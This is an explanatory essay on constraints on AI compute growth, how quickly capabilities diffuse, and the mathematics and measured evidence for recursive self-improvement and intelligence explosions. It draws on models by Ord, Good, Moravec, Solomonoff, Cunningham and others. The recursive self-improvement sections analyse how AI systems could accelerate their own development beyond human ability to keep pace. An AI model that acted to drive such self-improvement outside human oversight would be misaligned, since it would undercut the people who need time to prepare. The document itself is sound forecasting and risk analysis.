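The power needed for training runs grows more slowly than their compute, because chips become more efficient and longer runs spread the work over more time. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, up from just over 100 megawatts at the time. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes.

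The total supply will probably grow much more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the combined capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and more than 100 gigawatts is plausible by 2030 according to the forecast with EPRI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. Both figures imply growth of about 25 per cent a year. If chips keep becoming 40 per cent more efficient each year, the world's AI compute could then grow by a factor of about 1.75 a year, compared with 2.6 in the most recent year. The largest training runs could stay on trend until 2030 by taking a larger share of the power, as the leading developers have done with chips.

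Data centre developers in the United States are trying to avoid slow grid connections by building gas-fired generators on site. Gas turbines are scarce, and the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

Public opposition is growing as well. Community pushback stopped 16 American data centres in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and with them $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, but that includes delays. In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in the industry's favour (Political Wire,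 *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026).

The capacity lost so far is small. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, so $64 billion corresponds to about 1.7 gigawatts, or 6 per cent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Developers can also take a rejected project to another county. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid, and legislators in 14 states proposed such bans in early 2026. Maine's proposal failed by one vote in the House.

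### Chips, data and communication delays

Chip supply limits the speed of growth more than its final level, because manufacturers can keep adding capacity given enough years and money. The scarcest component at present is high-bandwidth memory, which holds data close to the processor and makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Manufacturers can upgrade an existing factory in about two years, but further expansion requires new ones.

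Data is a different kind of limit, because buying more chips does not produce more human writing. Under the usual rule for spending compute efficiently, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute, so five times the compute calls for about 2.2 times the text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would be training on the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

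Researchers disagree about how much this will slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, but it also cites research finding that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data. Models can also learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing programs and formal proofs. This helps least with tasks whose answers are hard to check.

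Communication between chips limits the size of a training run. Thousands of chips working on one model must keep exchanging results, and the more chips there are, the more time they spend waiting for each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that in a three-month run this waiting seriously reduces efficiency above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible. If training compute grows fivefold each year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it will reach the first threshold in 2027 and the second in 2031. Both thresholds could change, because the calculation assumes particular model shapes and a limit on how much data the chips process between exchanges. Distance between sites seems to be less of an obstacle, since a design in Epoch AI's collection spreads a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands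 of kilometres apart.

### Energy per operation and physical law

Efficiency gains will run out too, at least for conventional chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that these chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, that takes about 16 years. After that, compute could grow only as fast as the supply of electricity, unless engineers had found another way to build computers.

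The laws of physics allow far more computation per joule than today's chips achieve. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is over 200 million times as much, although each operation erases many bits. Computers that erase almost no information could in principle use even less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

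Energy supply has a physical ceiling as well. If the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity doubled every year, after about 22 years it would equal the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Exponential growth at that rate must therefore stop within a human lifetime. But the ceiling is almost 6 million times the present level, so it does not rule out a capability that needs a thousand times today's compute.

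### What happens to AI progress if compute slows

In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that cost, chip supply and traffic between processors would keep compute from growing as fast as it had in the previous decade. OpenAI had measured that rate in 2018 as a doubling every 3.4 months. Growth did slow, as CSET predicted, to a doubling every 5.2 months. But training compute has still risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, so the warning was of little help in predicting the consequences.

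The most explicit forecast of the effect on AI's abilities comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by the "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months. In their model, it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. In the long run this gives:

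growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when compute increases by one per cent. λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If γ, λ and β stay constant and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

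The formula is itself an asymptotic result, since it holds only after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that, at compute's current growth rate, half of any deviation disappears within months, so the approximation is good enough for a forecast over years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to straight lines with a common slope, which explains 91 per cent of the remaining variation, or 95 per cent after correcting for how well each model's size matched the amount of its training data. The lines flatten somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

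They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Systems that complete them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on that trend. This delay is longer because more of the necessary doublings fall in the slow period.

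*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow progress somewhat and developers partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, developers cannot compensate this way, because better algorithms come only from experiments that need the same scarce compute. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do enough of the research to make up for the shortage, and would fail if they did.

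How much a slowdown matters also depends on the threshold. The table shows two scenarios. In the first, training compute keeps growing by a factor of 5 each year. In the second, it does so for three more years, then grows by a factor of 1.49 each year because spending is flat.

| Compute needed, relative to today | Years if growth continues | Years if growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.9 | 2.9 |
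| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 25.5 |

The slowdown comes too late to delay a dangerous capability that needs 100 times today's compute, but it gives people eight more years to prepare for one that needs 10,000 times. Better algorithms would shorten all of these timescales. *Slowdown After 2028* concludes, more reassuringly, that progress comparable to the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years. That follows only if nothing replaces compute as the main source of progress.

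### When falling costs spread a capability

Another "eventually" argument holds that any capability one company develops will eventually be available to everyone, because costs keep falling. The growth rates support this. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model to a fixed standard by a factor of about five each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in a little over four years.

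The same progress also helps the largest investors. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everyone gets more performance from the same budget. The largest investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

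At the rates above, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs 2.8 years to match the leader's current model. If the leader's training budget grows 3.5-fold each year while the follower's stays fixed, the lag lengthens by about nine months every year. If the leader's spending reaches a ceiling, the lag stops growing. A limit on compute may therefore slow the arrival of new capabilities and shorten the time before others can copy them.

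For policy, the length of this lag matters more than the eventual outcome. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Toner argues that trying to stop the spread for good would require ever more intrusive controls, because each fall in cost gives more people access, and that governments should instead use the buffer to build defences.

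How long a buffer needs to be depends on the defence. A software company may repair a flaw in weeks, while a law that makes DNA manufacturers screen their orders can take years. Measures that only delay the spread, such as keeping a model's weights secret, will eventually fail, but they can still be worthwhile if they give a slow defence time to take effect.

The best available measure of the lag is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without paying for training. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated that the average gap was about three months. In May 2026, it still described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind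 in quality".

A lag of months is much shorter than the 2.8 years in the example above. Some open-weight developers have large budgets, and all of them can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. But an average over general tests may be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill, which could spread earlier or later than other skills. These estimates also start from the release of the leading model, and companies use their models internally before that. The extra time helps defenders only if they know about the capability, which is one reason why Pilz, Heim and Brown want the largest developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. With a three-month lag, a government that first learns of a capability when the model is released has three months to prepare, whereas a warning from the developer six months before release would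 give it nine.

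## Whether self-improvement can grow without limit: the mathematics

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. It is the basis of the best-known "eventually" argument about AI, which holds that once machines can design their own successors, they will far surpass human abilities. A shortage of computing power would slow AI progress less if AI systems did more of the research.

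### Good's argument and its hidden premise

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

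The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why the process would repeat. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than people could, and therefore one better than itself, which people designed. The same reasoning applies to every machine after that. Unless a disaster or a deliberate decision stops the process, Chalmers argued, it leads to machines as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

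But gains that keep shrinking may not add up to much. If the first successor is 50 per cent more intelligent and each later gain is half the one before, no machine is ever more than 2.4 times as intelligent as the first. Or suppose every gain is 50 per cent but each takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. Good's argument therefore needs the premise, which he did not state, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the gains from shrinking or slowing down too much.

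Another philosopher, David Thorstad, doubts this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Computer chip capacity, for example, doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research on chips became 18 times less productive, so companies used far more labour and money to maintain that pace. Thorstad adds that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, and that past fast growth cannot establish that it will.

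Better machines face harder problems but also bring more ability to them, so the outcome depends on whether difficulty or ability rises faster. Rising difficulty alone therefore does not refute Good's argument.

### The growth equation

Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that its speed of growth depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k sets the initial speed, and r is an elasticity: when A rises by 1 per cent, the speed of progress rises by about r per cent. If A starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

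A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is below 1, the expression in square brackets grows steadily for ever, and A is a fixed power of it. A therefore grows linearly if r is 0 and quadratically if r is ½. When r is above 1, the expression shrinks to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A goes to infinity at that moment because the power is negative. This is hyperbolic growth, the standard example of singular growth. When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially as eᵏᵗ.

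The table shows how many years A takes to reach various multiples of its starting level if k = 1, meaning that A initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year.

| r | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 10 | 30 | never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
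| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Only the last column changes abruptly at r = 1. The first tenfold gain takes 2.6 years at r = 0.9 and 2.1 years at r = 1.1. If a thousandfold gain is enough to be dangerous, the danger arrives after 10 years at r = 0.9 and after 5 years at r = 1.1, although only the second curve ever reaches infinity.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that as r approaches 1 from above, the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears. At r = 1.001 and k = 1, it is a thousand years away. That curve reaches a millionfold gain only about five weeks before the exponential curve does, so the two curves are the same for most purposes.

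When r is well above 1, nearly all the growth comes just before the singularity. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even if this model broke down three days before the singularity, its prediction of a thousandfold gain would still be correct.

Economists' models show how r can exceed 1 even though ideas get harder to find. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for research:

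dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Suppose the efficiency of AI software, A, grows according to dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If L is a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI systems do the research, better software increases the labour supply. With a fixed amount of compute, C, research labour is C × A, and substituting this for L makes the exponent on A r = 1 + λ − β.

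Growth therefore becomes infinite in a finite time if λ is larger than β, and whether it is larger has to be measured. Ord points out that the equation describes AI systems doing more research on the same chips, without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could make the systems more intelligent as well.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

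With the formula kAʳ, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Replace kAʳ with any function f(A) that stays positive. At a given level of A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, which matches the last row of the table. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

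The function A log A lies between these cases. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level grows like log log A, which has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. With natural logarithms and a start at about 2.7, A passes 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.4 units of time and reaches a million digits after 14.7. If the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite at time 1.

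*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that people add to the world's knowledge, W, at a constant rate, and that computers add to it in proportion to their total power. If that power equals W, knowledge grows exponentially. If it equals W², because knowledge makes computers both faster and more numerous, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec had expected knowledge to stay finite at every date in all the cases between W and W², so the location of the border between the two kinds of growth surprised him. By 2003 he had found the A log A case and a series of others even closer to the border.

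Growth of this kind might occur if AI researchers helped one another slightly, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. But Ord thinks only a narrow range of functions produces such growth. A little duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would be enough to prevent it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

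### Why the length of the loop matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the research. But developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI research the steps can last months or years.

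If every step takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A² again and A starting at 1, the solution to the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each step takes one unit, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is doubly exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

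Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He proves that, in a model with separate steps, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together, have a finite sum.
- The improvements, added together, have an infinite sum.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many trips finish before some finite date and raise A above every level.

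Self-improvement can reach a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in a finite time, only if the generation times have a finite sum. Times that shrink towards zero may still add up to infinity, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do, whereas 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2. Larger improvements cannot make up for times that shrink too slowly, but if the sum is finite, adding the same small amount in each generation is enough for a singularity.

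Two of Ord's examples show that this classification can be a poor guide to speed. Both loops start with A = 1. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, at about time 101. Yet by time 2.1, A has passed 10⁶⁰⁰ in the first loop and reached only about 3 in the second, where it does not reach 100 until time 63.

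### Solomonoff's doublings

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already built a model in which progress shortens the time to further progress. He assumed that human researchers alone halve the price of computing every four years, and that the rate of halving rises in proportion to the size of the research community, human and artificial. Money spent on computers adds artificial researchers. In the model, the community becomes infinite after roughly 4.5 years if each year's spending would buy, at the initial price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. This takes about 11 years if the spending would buy a tenth as much, and about 21 years if it would buy a hundredth.

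Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down as the date approached, but he thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold before then.

Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose AI systems do all the research on faster chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes 24 months. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and so on. The sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … is 48, so speed becomes infinite at month 48. This example meets both of Ord's conditions.

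Rising difficulty would not necessarily prevent this singularity. The 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites took place over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed about 14 per cent more work than the last. If that continued, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the previous one, instead of 50 per cent, and the singularity would move from month 48 to month 56. The total time becomes infinite only if the work at least doubles each time. The 18-fold fall is therefore weaker evidence against the feedback than it appears.

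But both calculations assume that research speeds up in proportion to the researchers' thinking. Factories, experiments and training runs take time that faster thinking cannot entirely remove. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. Speed reaches 64 times its starting level by month 48, after six doublings, and about 260,000 times by month 60, after eighteen.

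The next table repeats the calculation with other minimum times.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – |
| A quarter of a month | 256 times | 7 × 10¹⁶ times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 16 times |
| 24 months (no acceleration) | 4 times | 4 times |

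Any minimum doubling time removes the singularity, but growth can still be alarming if the minimum is short. At month 60, speed is four times what it would have been without feedback if the minimum is a year, and about 65,000 times if it is a month.

Ord expects different loops to have very different minimum times. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades, designing a better training method takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably stop producing gains early. Solomonoff's loop depends on new chips, and chip factories take years to build, so it might hardly accelerate. Loops that need only software can shorten further, down to the time that training and testing require.

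*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a similar limit using a separate model. In this model, an improvement in AI raises research productivity only after a delay, and a "reproduction number" compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements lead to larger improvements. But if it is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much developers spend on research. As the remaining problems get harder, the number falls below 1 and improvements stop leading to larger ones.

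Even so, AI improves extremely quickly in Burtsev's fastest scenario, which has a half-year delay and a fixed ceiling on ability. With strong feedback, AI takes less than six months to go from 50 to 80 per cent of the way to that ceiling, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the scenario shows that a delay and a ceiling permit growth this fast, but not that it is likely.

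### The choice of scale

All of these models treat ability as a number, but there is no agreed way to assign one. A standard chess rating, for example, is in effect the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly if measured by its rating, but exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year, if measured by its odds against a fixed opponent.

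Whether growth is singular depends less on this choice. If A goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so at the same date. Taking the logarithm therefore never changes whether there is a singularity, though it can change whether growth is super-exponential.

The agreement fails when one scale has a maximum and the other does not. Suppose an AI system gets 95 per cent of its tasks right, and that share rises by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per error goes from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite after five years. This means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. The infinity comes from the way of measuring, and physicists call a similar effect a coordinate singularity.

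Ord thinks the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks is a measure of this sort. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system could still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system could still solve much harder problems. Ord also doubts that rising scores on such a measure alone would quickly shorten generation times. Similarly, unlimited computational efficiency might not produce good results in fields that have no automatic way to check answers.

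### What measurements can and cannot show

Whether growth is singular depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. Growth can be slow over one range and faster later, or the reverse. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity unless we assume a particular formula.

For example, suppose that ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone who assumes that growth follows the formula kAʳ would infer that r is above 1 and that a singularity is coming. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. World population also once seemed to follow a hyperbola. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the population would become infinite by 2026, but *An overview of models of technological singularity*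 (Sandberg 2009) notes that it has departed from such curves since 1970.

Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as evidence against one. He would also look for evidence on whether r is changing, and on how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. When r is close to 1, even this evidence may not be enough to tell whether an explosion will happen, because small differences in the feedback have large effects and measurements of intelligence are rough.

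Data about the next tenfold gain are useful even if we cannot use them to tell whether growth continues without limit. In the first table, an error of 0.1 in r moves the date of a tenfold gain by a few months and the date of a millionfold gain by years, so a rough estimate of r is good enough for planning as far ahead as the tenfold gain.

### Ceilings and a constant speed-up

Some growth theorists reject equations with r above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model can be useful without holding forever. The equations of gravity also produce infinities where the theory stops applying, but physicists use them successfully everywhere else. An objection similar to the theorists' would rule out exponential growth too. Nothing can expand through space faster than light, so growth that depends on physical resources must eventually be no faster than the cube of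 time, but this limit doesn't help forecast the next decade.

Ord is equally cautious about his own results. His categories describe what happens as time or ability goes to infinity, and a real process may depart from the model long before then. He hopes the categories will still be natural for finite processes, as classes of running time often are for real computers, but he does not claim to have shown this. The hope fails for the new 3SUM algorithm, which belongs to a better class but is no faster on any input that could exist.

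AI systems might stop improving at any of several ceilings that Ord lists:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
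- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same compute.
- **Training data.** Existing data contain little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people have never put into words.
- **The starting system.** Limitations of the first self-improving AI may stall the process before it meets any other ceiling.

An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of a perfect reasoner, and two explosions could end at different levels. In the example with a one-month minimum, a ceiling at about 1,000 times the starting speed stops growth at month 51.5. A ceiling a thousand times higher stops it only ten months later but allows far more powerful systems.

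Ord thinks a minimum generation time may well limit growth before any ceiling does. On this account, progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until it levels off near a ceiling.

RSI could be dangerous even if it did not change the shape of the growth curve. If human researchers alone would have raised ability along the curve A(t), a constant tenfold speed-up would give A(10t), or a decade of progress every year. A time horizon that would have doubled every seven months would double every three weeks. Ord expects safety research, company decisions and society's understanding of the technology to speed up less. Each new model would also be a larger jump from the last, so people would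 have less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

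## Whether the feedback is strong enough: measured values for AI research

A one-time speed-up of AI research can look the same as a self-sustaining acceleration for a year or two. Later, progress slows again after a one-time speed-up because ideas get harder to find, while a self-sustaining acceleration continues even if companies add no more chips or researchers. Economists have tried to tell which to expect by measuring how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

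### The elasticity condition

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if λ, which measures how much extra research labour helps, is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software efficiency, A, multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, growth is 15 per cent faster after each doubling. If the values are swapped, it is 13 per cent slower.

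Economists write the condition as λ/β > 1. They call this ratio the returns to research effort and usually label it r. It differs from the exponent r in dA/dt = kAʳ, which is 1 + λ − β here, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

Past growth rates give an estimate of λ/β even if nobody knows λ and β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both have tripled every year, the ratio is 1.

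This version of the condition assumes that AI does all the research, but today's systems do only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, by making them easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI systems that contribute more research. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity is the sum over all routes. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the total is above 1. For example, if the direct route contributes 0.3 and the route through AI contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the total is 0.7, which is too low.

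### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into this condition, which they rearranged as a product of three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They took both to have tripled each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For the last factor, they found that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

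The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each ECI point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that using Claude makes them four times as productive. If 16 points produced that fourfold gain, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, a gain of 9 per cent. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

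Other estimates of algorithmic progress would change the threshold a great deal. The table uses the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list and leaves their other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
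| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough.

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. It should be a weighted average of the growth rates of the number of researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, but the companies do not publish the weights. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent.

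The evidence on how much AI helps researchers is the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 per cent per point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

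Another way to estimate the gain is to measure output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic models this implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research also depends on compute.

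But an average over 16 points may hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had added nothing, the last eight would account for the whole fourfold gain, at 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The calibration therefore suggests that feedback was too weak over the period as a whole, but does not rule out that it has passed the threshold with the latest models.

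It also holds the supply of chips constant. In practice, more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, and this loop adds to the feedback from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues left the chip loop out of their numbers, partly because it works more slowly.

The factor of 6.5 may not hold if compute stops growing, because some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large models. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only as long as training compute kept up with them, so AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, and that they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs if it stopped.

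### When compute limits research

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not increase the supply of compute. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, extra thought can largely replace experiments, for example by picking the most promising ones. If σ is below 1, the supply of compute sets a ceiling on research effort that extra labour cannot raise.

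*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this implies for self-improvement. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts towards that condition, because labour contributes only part of the research. If σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if ideas get *easier* to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

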